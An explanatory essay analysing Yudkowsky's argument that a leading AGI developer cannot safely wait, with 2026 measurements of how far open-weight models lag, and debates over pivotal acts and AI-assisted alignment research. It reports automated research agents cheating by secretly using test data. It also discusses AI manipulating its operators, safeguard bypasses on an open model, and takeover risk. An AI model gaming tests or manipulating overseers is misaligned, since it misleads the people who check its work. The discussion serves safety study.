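# Yudkowsky's argument that the first AGI developer cannot simply wait

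## The argument and its premises

Eliezer Yudkowsky is a writer and AI researcher who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of very capable AI. He holds that alignment, the task of getting an AI to do what its makers intend, is very hard. He also holds that without alignment, a sufficiently powerful artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with the general problem-solving ability of humans or more, would kill everyone. He therefore argued that a careful company that builds AGI first cannot protect the world just by declining to run it at full strength, because less careful groups will soon be able to build the same thing.

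Yudkowsky made the argument in a chatroom in early September 2021, while answering questions from invited guests, nearly all of them anonymous. MIRI (2021) published an edited and partly redacted transcript on 11 November as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*. According to MIRI's summary, the situation looked "incredibly grim" to him because the field had made almost no progress on alignment. In June 2022 he restated the argument in "AGI Ruin", a numbered list of reasons to expect that AGI will kill everyone. MIRI now hosts a revised edition, which changes some of the vocabulary but keeps the figures in points 4 and 5, which contain most of the case against waiting.

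### Five premises

Yudkowsky scattered the steps over both texts. Put in order, they come to five premises and a conclusion.

1. An AGI becomes lethal if its owner gives it enough extra computing power. In the chat Yudkowsky pictured a system that its owner can "crank up" in this way, and a long period in which it is not aligned well enough for anyone to survive the cranking. Waiting is only an option because of this period. He had earlier expected fast progress to come from an AI that improves itself, which would leave little time to hold back. By 2021 he found it more plausible that a developer could stay for a while at a level short of superintelligence.

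2. Other groups get the same capability within months or a few years. Point 4 of "AGI Ruin" gives the reason: GPUs, the chips that AI systems run on, are everywhere, and researchers keep improving algorithms and publishing them. In the chat he added theft of the code.

3. At least one of these groups turns the system up. One participant doubted this, since nobody actually wants an unaligned AGI. Yudkowsky replied that many of the people then in the field would build one because they would find it "super neat" or very profitable, and would not expect it to destroy the world. Fear could have the same effect, if builders who foresee an arms race push ahead too early.

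4. Aligning a system strong enough to stop the others takes longer than the lag, which is the time between the leading developer reaching a capability and another group reaching it. Yudkowsky said this in the chat when a participant asked why a few cooperating projects could not build an aligned AGI and use it to prevent the catastrophe.

5. Nothing weaker stops them. In point 5 of "AGI Ruin" he compares a system that is safe because it is weak to a sponge: harmless, and no obstacle to anyone else. Hence his demand for a "pivotal act", a single action strong enough to stop anyone else from building an AGI that destroys the world. In the chat he also ruled out agreements among a handful of projects, or among major governments unwilling to start nuclear wars over the matter.

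If all five premises hold, waiting only postpones the disaster. Yudkowsky applies this to the leaders as a group as well as to a single company. He calls the period before some less careful group can also build AGI the "time limit". In point 4, he writes that if every powerful actor holds back together, they delay the time limit but do not lift it, unless progress in both hardware and software stops completely across the Earth.

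### How long before the others arrive

Yudkowsky gave no single figure for the lag. It changes from passage to passage:

| Passage | Who else has the capability | Time after the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Chat, on cooperation between projects | "somebody else" | 3 months or 2 years |
| Chat, on the order of arrival | a second group, perhaps Anthropic | 1 year |
| Chat, same reply | Facebook AI Research, home hobbyists, intelligence agencies | from about 2 years |
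| Chat, on closing research only in the last months | one group after another | 3 months for the first |
| "AGI Ruin", point 4 | five other actors | 2 years |
| "AGI Ruin", points 5 and 7 | Facebook AI Research | 6 months |
| "AGI Ruin", point 6 | "somebody else" | 6 months or 3 years |
| "AGI Ruin", point 7 | an open-source group, if someone stops Facebook | 1 year |

Yudkowsky gave the fullest version of the argument in his reply on the order of arrival. He expected DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, to get AGI first. Unless a state immediately stole the code and ran it with more computing power, somebody else would follow a year later. If the second developer was Anthropic, a new AI company at the time, he could imagine it holding back too. "In 2 years" the technology would start to reach Facebook AI Research, hobbyists and intelligence agencies copying code from one another, and he did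 not see how the world could survive past that point. It is unclear from his wording whether he counted the two years from DeepMind's success or the second developer's.

Yudkowsky forecast that a growing number of groups would replicate the leader's AGI, and his estimate for Facebook was more often six months than two years. People often summarise this as a forecast that Facebook alone would do so after two years. He offered no measurements to support any of these numbers. The spread matters because a leader with three years can attempt things that would be impossible in three months.

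### Why Facebook AI Research

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and a pioneer of the neural-network methods behind modern AI, joined Facebook in December 2013 as the founding director of Facebook AI Research (FAIR), according to Fortune (2025). *Facebook wants better A.I. tools. But superintelligent systems?* (Kahn, 2020) reports that he set up the lab with the explicit goal of human-like intelligence. Its products included PyTorch, a free and widely used programming tool for machine learning, and RoBERTa, a language model that helped Facebook detect hate speech.

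The lab was clearly competent, and its leaders said openly that they had little fear of AGI. Jerome Pesenti, who then headed Facebook's AI work, told Kahn, "I don't believe in AGI". In May 2020 tweets reproduced by The Next Web, he called it "a meaningless concept" and complained that talk of machines taking over distracted from real issues such as fairness. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued that AI never needed to evolve, so it never developed the survival instinct that gives rise to the urge to dominate.

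That essay set off a public argument among researchers, recorded in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. The computer scientist Stuart Russell objected that a machine needs no instincts to resist being switched off. A machine whose sole aim is to fetch coffee, he argued, has a reason to disable anyone who might switch it off, because it cannot fetch coffee once it is off. LeCun answered that one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine open-ended objectives without safeguards, and denied that there was a high risk of building an existential threat by accident. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, raised a worry close to Yudkowsky's. He asked how anyone could guarantee, even if safeguards exist, that no single person would act stupidly or greedily and release a dangerous AI.

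In point 4 Yudkowsky describes the lab's leaders as people who "vocally disdain all talk of AGI safety". That is harsh on LeCun, who argued his side at length and proposed his own safeguards. But the argument holds even without disdain, as long as the leaders sincerely believe their system is safe. They would then see no reason to leave it turned down, and would think that anyone who did so was throwing away a lead.

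The lab's circumstances have since changed. LeCun's departure became public in November 2025. Mathrubhumi (2025) reported that by then Mark Zuckerberg had made "superintelligence" a priority at Meta, Facebook's parent company, and had placed LeCun under Alexandr Wang, who headed a new unit, Superintelligence Labs. These changes hardly affect the argument, because Facebook AI Research serves in it as an example of any capable group whose leaders dismiss the danger, and Yudkowsky says that stopping that one lab would leave others.

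### How long alignment takes

Yudkowsky's standard for alignment is low. He would accept a powerful AGI that completes some decisive piece of engineering with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He also thinks the problem can be solved. He writes in "AGI Ruin" that researchers with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. But he argues that without such a textbook they will run out of time, and that a failure at a dangerous level of capability would leave nobody to try again.

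Yudkowsky had argued for part of this years earlier. *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* (2017) compares two imaginary projects with access to the same ideas and similar computing power, one that cuts every corner and one that hurries where it can but stays careful enough to keep its chance of success above 25 per cent. He proposed that the careful project will normally take at least 50 per cent longer or two years longer, whichever is less. He supported this largely with examples from engineering. A space probe that nobody can repair after launch needs far more checking beforehand, and NASA has produced almost bug-free code for some projects at a hundred times the usual cost per line.

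This is plausible, but the case against waiting needs a stronger claim. If the reckless project takes a year, the careful one needs at least six months more. That is too long if the next group is three months behind, but may be acceptable if it is two years behind. Since the proposed minimum delay is never more than two years, it cannot by itself show that a two-year lead is too short. In the chat, Yudkowsky also said that the leader could not align a strong enough system in those two years. That is a judgement about how hard the technical problem is, and a reader can accept everything in the 2017 piece and still reject it.

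His MIRI colleague Nate Soares tried to show what could cause the delay. In a list written in July 2017 and later published as *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn their lead*, he imagines a company that could, if reckless, have its system improving itself within a year. The company wants alarms that go off when the system thinks in forbidden ways, but finds that it cannot read the system's thoughts. Or it discovers that the system's goals differ from its own, and that setting a new goal would take a huge amount of training data that does not exist for the task. Each discovery adds months of redesign or retraining. Soares warned readers against taking his examples as representative, and because they are hypothetical, they make a long delay plausible but don't establish how long it would be. The introduction to the published list includes a practical conclusion that he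 and Yudkowsky shared, which is that survival requires a very safety-conscious group that keeps its secrets and can hope to reach AGI with a lead of more than a year.

A slower method of building AI faces the same problem. One participant in the chat suggested designing advanced technology "the hard way", using AI only to speed up steps that humans already know how to check. Yudkowsky replied that China would end the world using code stolen from DeepMind that did things the easy way, "50 years of natural R&D time" before the careful method was ready. Even if the participant's method is perfectly safe, in Yudkowsky's view it fails because somebody else will use a faster one.

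### When waiting would work

Another participant summarized the argument as follows. The nearest competitor is at most N years behind, where N is less than two, and getting from the ability to build an unaligned AGI to an aligned one takes longer than N years. Yudkowsky did not dispute this summary and went on to the participant's next question. By the same reasoning, waiting works only if alignment takes less than N years.

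The leader's deadline depends on the first group that would run its system at a dangerous level of capability, which may not be the nearest competitor, since that one may be careful too. Let R be the time by which this first reckless group lags behind the leader, and let A be the time the leader needs to align a system able to stop the others. Waiting works if A is smaller than R. Suppose A is 18 months, a second developer arrives after 12 months and a third after 24. If the second developer is reckless, the leader is six months too late. If the second holds back and the third is reckless, the leader has six months to spare, provided that it then uses its system to stop the others. Good security and successful persuasion both help by lengthening R.

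They would have to work on a growing number of groups. Suppose each of the five other actors in point 4 holds back with probability 0.8. Yudkowsky gives no such probability; this one is for illustration. If the five decide independently, the chance that all of them hold back is 0.8^5, or about 0.33, which leaves about a two-in-three chance that at least one goes ahead. For even odds that all five hold back, each would have to do so with a probability of about 0.87, and for a 90 per cent chance, about 0.98. With ten actors at 0.8, the chance that all hold back drops to about 0.11.

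The result depends heavily on the strong assumption that the five choose independently. If all five would make the same choice for the same reasons, the chance that all hold back is 0.8. Real cases could fall in between. For example, if there is an even chance of an alarming public demonstration, and each actor's probability of restraint is 0.95 with it and 0.65 without it, the average is still 0.8 but the chance that all five hold back is about 0.44. If instead each group's restraint makes the prize more tempting for the rest, the chance falls below 0.33, and it reaches zero in the extreme case where exactly one of the five always goes ahead. The groups also differ in Yudkowsky's account. He expected the more careful ones to arrive early and weaker, less careful ones to keep coming, so a probability that fits DeepMind or Anthropic may be far too high for the fifth arrival.

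Yudkowsky still thinks a delay has value. In a preface to the published transcript, he says the AI researcher Andrew Critch reminded him that pessimism about cooperation can be self-fulfilling, because people who think it impossible will not try. He therefore adds that some of the leading people, at DeepMind and Anthropic for example, would in his opinion rather coordinate than destroy the world. His pessimism was about what happens once the technology has spread further. He argues that anyone who shares their preference should be willing to join forces with Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, or with whoever else is in front and seems to want the world to survive. Even if the world ends a year later, when other parties jump in, he considers that better than its ending immediately. He writes "Maybe the horse will sing", referring to an old story in which a condemned man gains a year's reprieve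 by promising to teach the king's horse to sing.

This is in slight tension with his answer in the chat to a participant who wanted to slow research by stirring up public fear. He asked what three months or two years of delay would be for, "if we all die at the end". The difference seems to be what each delay would sacrifice. He thought a campaign of fear would lose a great deal of goodwill and might well end with governments racing to build AGI themselves. A leader who leaves an unaligned system turned down gives up nothing comparable, and on Yudkowsky's premises turning it up first would only bring the same end sooner.

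## How fast other developers catch up

The second premise, that other groups soon get the same capability, is the easiest to check against experience. In 2026 the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, trailed the best closed models by roughly two to ten months, depending on the test. That lag is well under the two years Yudkowsky often allowed and close to his shorter figures. But most of this evidence concerns capabilities that the leading developer was already selling, while his argument is about a system that its developer holds back.

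### How a capability spreads

A rival can reach the same result without copying anything, because the leading laboratories read the same papers, buy similar chips and try many of the same ideas. Several are usually close in capability. In October 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many standard tests into one number. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had matched a slightly weaker Anthropic model. The nearest rival's lag can therefore be about zero. A tie does not prove that the laboratories made their discoveries independently, since employees change companies and take what they know with them.

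Publication makes rediscovery easier. In the *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, Yudkowsky set out a scale of five steps: a quiet internal result, an announced and demonstrated result, a paper describing how to get it, the code, and the trained model. Each step takes away more of the time left before AGI. He regarded that time as a common resource that researchers have an incentive to use up, because they gain status and higher salaries while everyone shares the loss. Even a bare demonstration helps rivals, because they learn that the result is possible. He wanted DeepMind to let its researchers keep discoveries secret and still be promoted.

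He also thought that secrecy begun in the last months would come too late. He argued that by the time it is obvious that a system will scale to AGI, "almost all the prerequisites will already be out there", and somebody else will need only three more months. Suppose a system depends on ten advances and its developer has published nine. Hiding the tenth delays a rival only by the time it takes to find one idea. A developer who wanted a long lead would have to hide the intermediate steps as well, starting years earlier.

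Theft could cut the lag to almost nothing. Yudkowsky expected that if 150 employees knew the ideas and every system administrator could reach the code, the ideas would leak in conversations over a beer, and people of doubtful loyalty would copy them once a crisis was visible. In one of his scenarios, the Chinese, Russian and French intelligence services all steal an AGI. China and Russia decide not to run it, but France gives it to three French companies, and everybody dies. The lags below do not account for theft, because a state that had stolen a model would have little reason to announce it.

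Developers can train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, a practice called distillation, without breaking into another company's systems. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) presents a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents that describe the practice spreading from academic experiments to mainstream industry. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model. They added translations to make 10,750 examples for further training a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities, and developers who use it still need advanced chips.

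Sources disagree about how much of the catching up distillation explains. According to a US official, Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason that Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry responded to the American complaints by saying that many US firms had distilled Chinese models too. The disagreement matters for Yudkowsky's premise because a rival cannot train on answers it never sees. If Washington is right, a developer that kept its AGI entirely in-house would gain a good deal of time, but it would gain less if the other factors matter as much.

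Finally, the same capability gets cheaper every year. *Open-weight models*, the research group Epoch AI's page of findings on such models, includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the best AI within a year or less. Yudkowsky is therefore realistic to list "home hobbyists", at least as users of models that others have trained, though they are still far from able to train a leading model themselves.

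### From GPT-3 to Muse Spark

Facebook's own record is close to a direct test of the two-year figure. OpenAI published the paper on GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, in May 2020 and kept the model private. In May 2022 Meta released OPT-175B, a model of the same size built to match GPT-3, and offered the full model to researchers on request. The lag was just under two years, even though OpenAI had gone as far as the third step on Yudkowsky's scale. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, had followed sooner, launching a model of about the same size in August 2021, fifteen months after GPT-3. Ben Cottier's 2022 study of how large language models spread identified access to computing power as the main obstacle for followers.

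Meta then became much faster. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip and AI industries, describes the Llama 2 model that Facebook AI Research shipped in 2023 as the first open model to approach the frontier, meaning the best models of the day. A year later Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind on release, by the calculation of Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

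OpenAI's o1, the first widely known model trained to reason at length before answering, is a better test of partial secrecy. OpenAI demonstrated it in September 2024 but kept the training recipe secret, which corresponds to the second step on the scale. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model of the same kind, in January 2025. Raschka puts the gap at 130 days, a little over four months, which is not far from the three months Yudkowsky predicted if a developer hid only the last piece.

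In 2026 Meta was still close to the leaders. Its Muse Spark model came out on 8 April 2026 and scored 155.11 on Epoch AI's index. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 155.28 on 5 February, so Meta was about two months behind, although the uncertainty around both scores is much larger than the difference. Meta offered Muse Spark only through its own servers and did not release the weights. In December 2026 the strongest American open-weight model was Amazon's Ergo. When Yudkowsky gave Facebook six months to catch up, in 2022, the company had just taken almost two years to match GPT-3. Within about two years of his writing, six months had become an overestimate.

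### Lags measured in 2026

The measurements vary partly because of differences in method. Raschka counts the days from when a closed model on general release first had a given score to when the weights of a model with the same score became public. This gives the lag at its shortest, because the lag then grows until a better open model is released. For example, Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model of late 2026, was 64 days behind on 4 November and 93 on 3 December.

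Epoch AI averages over such fluctuations. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available that day and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, compared with three months from January 2023 to October 2025. The 2026 average rises to six months if the open model must have a higher estimated score than the model it catches.

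Two analyses use different kinds of test. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks, eight of them private, so developers cannot see the questions. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, covers hacking skills. The institute gave models 70 short tasks and also tested them on simulated computer networks, where one 32-step attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a later estimate for hacking skills.

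| Source and test | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, general index, at release | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days |
| Raschka, general index, at release | Amazon Ergo | 175 days |
| Epoch AI, general index, daily average | best available | 4 months (6 by the stricter test) |
| *How far behind are open models?*, public benchmarks | best available | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, private benchmarks | best available | 8–10 months |
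| AISI, short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | just under 7 months |
| Barry, hacking index | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

Followers look best on public tests. Epoch AI thinks a plausible reason is that open-weight developers tune their models more aggressively to those tests. For example, *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses a general index of mostly public benchmarks, rates DeepSeek V4 Pro level with a closed model released 2.2 months earlier, the smallest gap on its record. On the short hacking tasks, AISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro comparable to a model released five months earlier. On the 32-step attack, it did worse than a seven-month-old model that had not been the best of its time. An AGI able to do the things Yudkowsky fears would have to carry out long plans, so the longer lags are probably more relevant.

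It is not clear whether the gap is closing. *How far behind is open-source AI?* finds that the lag peaked at nearly 10 months in December 2024 and shrank to between 2 and 3.5 months by mid-2026. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. AISI found that the lag in hacking narrowed from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months. But none of the 2026 measurements shows a two-year lag, which was realistic for Meta in 2022.

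### A capability that its developer held back

Project Glasswing is the nearest thing to a trial of a developer holding back an advanced model. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as the first AI model able to build sophisticated software attacks from start to finish on its own. Through Glasswing, it gave access only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Five months later, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that similarly capable models "have now arrived". GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was open-weight, and in their simulated tests simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time.

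Five months is only a rough figure. The headline of Abdullahi (2026), *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*, puts the Chinese model close to Mythos Preview, not level with it. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was the firm's best result for an openly available model, but it was still behind the leading models. Anthropic must also have had Mythos Preview for some time before announcing it, so the lag is longer than five months if measured from when the model first existed.

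Among closed developers, the capability was hardly exclusive. AISI ranked Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same month, among the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen. The order of arrival resembles Yudkowsky's forecast for AGI, in which a second large laboratory follows almost at once and a less guarded group some months later. Glasswing also suggests that restricting access does not delay other developers by years, since few outsiders can have had the chance to distil Mythos Preview directly. This is only one case, though, and Anthropic had been selling earlier models, which outsiders could have distilled.

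### What a lag means in capability

When progress is fast, a lag of a few months can be a large difference. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks their "time horizon". A model with a one-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a skilled human an hour. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that horizons on its largely software-based tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. If the leader and a follower L months behind both improve at that rate, the leader's horizon is 2^(L/3.6) times as long as the follower's.

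On METR's measure, a three-month lead gives a developer about a 1.8-fold advantage, a six-month lead about 3.2-fold and a two-year lead about 100-fold. The best public models had reached 27 hours, so a follower six months behind would be at about eight and a half hours, and one two years behind at 16 minutes. The measured lags are mostly under ten months, so the leader's advantage over the best open-weight models is probably less than sevenfold, not counting the leader's unreleased models.

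These factors bear on what a leader could accomplish while it is ahead, but the leader cannot work out from them how long it can safely wait. If a system became lethal at some fixed level of capability, a follower with a third of the leader's horizon would be harmless now and would still reach that level six months after the leader.

### Why the lead could widen

Every measured lag starts from a model's release or announcement, but leading companies keep some of their best models unreleased for safety or commercial reasons. If a laboratory uses a model internally for six months before releasing it, and an open-weight rival matches it three months after the release, the true lag is nine months, not the measured three.

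Computing power is also unevenly spread. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10 per cent to China. If AGI needs vastly more computing power than today's models, a shortage of chips may hold back Chinese developers, but it would slow Meta or Amazon less. The shortage also matters less over time for any given capability, because the amount of computing power added worldwide each quarter is doubling every nine months, and better algorithms reduce how much that capability requires.

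Commercial advantages may help the leaders stay ahead. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that closed laboratories could pull ahead by training their models directly on user feedback, and that revenue from AI pays for further investment. A developer that gives its model away sees less of how people use it and earns less from it.

The largest change would come from AI that speeds up AI research. Suppose a leader's system doubles the pace of its research, while a rival six months behind continues at the old pace. After a year, the leader has made two years' worth of progress and the rival one, so the gap has grown from six months' work at the old pace to eighteen. But the rival will get a similar system when it reaches the same level, six months after the leader. If its research then speeds up equally, it will still reach each later level six months after the leader,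 although the difference in capability at any given moment will be larger than before. The leader gains time only if something prevents the rival from repeating the acceleration, such as a shortage of chips or better secrecy by the leader.

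## Why a short lead is said to require a pivotal act

A developer with a lead of a few months could use it to study its system, warn governments or try to stop every other project. Yudkowsky argues that only stopping the others would save the world, and that doing so requires an AI well beyond human ability. His argument rests on premise 4, that aligning such a system takes longer than the lead lasts, and premise 5, that no weaker system could stop the other projects. Both premises are harder to test than the length of the lead, and for years the two sides could only argue about what an AI of a given strength could do and how dangerous it would be.

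### From a deadline to a powerful AI

In September 2021 Yudkowsky had a written conversation with Richard Ngo, an AI governance researcher. They started from the time limit, which Yudkowsky again put at three months to two years. He said that if people could protect the world from later developers without superintelligence, they could do it already, and he knew of no act that would work. On this argument, the leader needs its AI to do something that people cannot.

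Yudkowsky argues in points 6 and 7 of *AGI Ruin* that stopping the other developers takes a very powerful AI, because they do not want to be stopped and are about as capable as the leader. To make the difference, the AI must find plans that the leader's own staff were not close to finding. He concludes that such an AI cannot be "passively safe", meaning safe because it is too weak to do serious harm. He compares it to a nuclear core, which stays safe only as long as its designers' safeguards keep working. The leader therefore has to align the AI before using it, and has to finish before the time limit.

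A "pivotal weak act" would avoid the problem. It would use an AI weak enough to be passively safe, prevent any other AGI from destroying the world a year later, and still be something people cannot do today. Yudkowsky says that no such act exists and that there is no reason to expect one. In point 11 he also rejects building up to a strong act through safe practice. Training an AI through a million failed attempts at nanotechnology would be too expensive, so the AI would have to carry both its skill and its alignment over from cheaper tasks to one unlike anything in its training.

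Even if people cannot stop the other projects now, a superhuman AI may not be the only thing that can. The obstacle may be that governments refuse to help, and they could change their minds once AGI exists. Or the work may be too much for the available staff, in which case a very large number of AIs with ordinary human ability might be enough. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, takes a similar view in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, his June 2022 reply to "AGI Ruin". He expects early AIs to carry out impressive projects by learning smaller tasks with quick feedback and combining those skills in large collaborations. He thinks point 11 leaves out the kind of system developers are likely to build.

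### "Melt all GPUs"

Yudkowsky's standard example of a pivotal act is to build microscopic self-replicating machines, release them into the open air and use them only to melt all GPUs. He says he does not advocate this, and that it would be needlessly hard to align because the machines would have to find chips in an enormously complicated environment. He uses the example to illustrate how much power a pivotal act requires, though he thinks it slightly overstates this, and how far any such act lies outside the policies that people now consider acceptable. He told Ngo that he had another act in mind that would be easier to align, but he did not describe it.

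Yudkowsky also uses the example to test alignment proposals. He asks how a proposed method would help align a system that could shut down every GPU in the world. He finds that many clever-sounding proposals fail immediately, either because the system could not do anything so powerful or because a system powerful enough to do it would no longer be easy to align.

But Yudkowsky does not say what the easier act is, so nobody can check how much power the easiest one would take. Melting the GPUs would certainly stop the other projects for a while, but something much milder might also work. A pivotal act need not destroy property. For example, a leader might use AGI to build fast-running emulations of human brains, then have thousands of copies of its best thinkers watch the world's AI projects and step in only where one became dangerous. That would still take technology far beyond today's, so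 it would not count as a weak act.

People also use "pivotal act" for acts of very different sizes. A commenter on *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* distinguished gaining control of the world forever from preventing any other AGI from gaining it for the foreseeable future, which might be much easier. Yudkowsky's argument requires only prevention. The edition of "AGI Ruin" that MIRI now hosts changes "pivotal act" to "pivotal use" in points 6 and 7, but not in points 11 and 30, and the requirement is the same as in the original.

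### Ngo's proposal to speed up alignment research

Ngo suggested that the leader could instead use its AI to make progress on alignment faster than people can. If that worked, the leader might finish the alignment work within its lead, and premise 4 would be false.

Yudkowsky replied that having an AI solve alignment is more dangerous than having it do engineering. An AI that designs tiny machines has to understand physics and chemistry, but one that solves alignment has to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail. An unaligned system would need those same abilities to improve itself and manipulate its operators. He said that if a developer could trust an AI with that work, it would make more sense to first perform some other pivotal act that requires less alignment.

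Ngo doubted that these abilities have to come together. Evolution shaped people to seek power and made them only incidentally good at science, whereas developers can train an AI on science alone. He imagined a system that did excellent research over a few hours or days but lost track of its purpose over a month, because nobody had trained it to work for longer. Yudkowsky agreed that such limits were sensible precautions but did not think all of them together would make the work safe. He compared Ngo's hope to hoping for a system that drives red cars very well but cannot drive blue ones. When Ngo asked whether training could produce an AI that spent 99% of its effort on the problem and 1% on manipulating people, Yudkowsky answered that a designer of nanomachines that spends 1% of its time thinking about how to kill its operators is lethal.

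He allowed one exception, for a pivotal act that consisted only of proving theorems, which a computer can check. If somebody found one, he would consider it the obvious research to pursue. He argued that science was harder because a scientist has to form hypotheses about the real world and plan experiments in it.

Ngo complained that the framing of pivotal acts "builds in doom by default". He has a point, because under that framing a use of AI counts only if it stops all rivals by itself, and even a large number of partial improvements counts for nothing. Ngo and Yudkowsky record in the sequel that Nate Soares, who moderated, later traced their disagreement to whether general problem-solving ability quickly turns a harmless system into a frightening one, and to how easily politics or harmless AI could end the period of danger.

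### AI agents as alignment researchers

Christiano agrees with Ngo about the order of events. He expects AI to speed up alignment research greatly by the time it can double the pace of AI research as a whole, and before it becomes catastrophically dangerous. He concedes that AIs may still fail to solve alignment, as people did.

Researchers could begin to test this in 2026. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 ten faults to reduce in small language models, including deception, flattery of the user and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tried each for about half an hour on a single GPU and built on one another's results. The best methods reduced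 all ten faults. They also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

Twenty-eight people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to devise a method. Their ideas covered seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat theirs on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a fair contest, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' winning score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. They also caught and excluded cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, including some in which an agent had secretly used the test data.

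The experiment is evidence against Yudkowsky's claim that AIs useful for alignment research must already be extremely dangerous. It also weakens premise 4, but only for faults that people can already measure. How much that helps depends on how much of the alignment work involves such faults. If AIs do a fraction f of the work s times as fast as people, and people do the rest afterwards, a job of A months takes A(1 − f + f/s). Suppose alignment would take 18 months without AI and a reckless rival is 12 months behind. If AIs do half the work ten times as fast, the leader finishes in 9.9 months. If they do a quarter, the leader needs almost 14 months and is too late. To finish within 12 months, the leader must hand over more than a third of the work to AIs, however fast they are.

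Somebody also has to decide which research is worth doing. Chen and colleagues started each of 30 further runs from one human idea, and these did no better than 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. But the agents could quickly test every idea against a score. Without such a score, somebody has to judge in advance which lines of research are promising. If AIs judge this badly, people still have to do it, and the leader saves less time.

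### Whether people can check the results

A leader that lets AIs do its alignment research has to know whether to believe them. In point 30, Yudkowsky argues that people could not check a plan good enough to save the world. The plan would rest on facts that only the AI had discovered, so people could not foresee all its effects. Christiano thinks this is probably wrong and clearly overconfident, because checking a solution is much easier than finding one in almost every field of research.

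Chen and colleagues' experiment fits Christiano's view, since tests decided which methods worked. But they chose measurable faults partly so that tests could decide this. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute argue that much of alignment research has no such tests. A developer cannot put a powerful AI in a position to cause a catastrophe and watch what it does, so the developer has to test something safer and judge what the result implies. People are systematically bad at some of these judgements.

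Bowkis and colleagues argue that training AI researchers on human approval is enough to cause trouble, even if the AIs are not plotting against anyone. The mistakes that survive this training are the ones reviewers are least likely to notice. AIs may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under test that it is being tested.

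Combining test results can also introduce error. Suppose five tests would each miss a dangerous system one time in ten. If their failures are independent, all five miss it once in 100,000 cases. But if all five depend on the same assumption, and that assumption has a one-in-twenty chance of being false, the chance that all five miss it is at least one in twenty. AIs with the same training are especially likely to share assumptions.

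In most sciences, later experiments correct such errors. A developer of AGI might discover its error only after turning the system up, when it could be too late to correct it. Automation can make a leader believe that it has finished within its lead when it has not, and a deadline gives the leader a motive to believe this. This gives premise 4 some support that does not depend on Yudkowsky's views about deep intelligence.

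### Partial measures against the other groups

The argument needs premise 5 because even a complete solution to alignment would not stop a group that ignores it. Ngo proposed two measures that would require a far less powerful AI than melting GPUs would. An AI could help monitor AGI projects so closely that the United States and China could work together without either suspecting the other of racing in secret. Or it could supply arguments, demonstrations or proofs of the danger strong enough to persuade the main decision-makers to slow AGI development.

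Yudkowsky answered that countries would not accept effective monitoring, and that the monitoring they would accept would fail once the know-how had spread. He equated sufficiently compelling arguments with superhuman manipulation, which he considered about the worst domain in which to try to align an AI. That objection does not address Ngo's suggestion of demonstrating a dangerous system, which need not involve manipulating anybody. Such a demonstration may not be possible until the system exists, which would explain why people cannot "just do it now".

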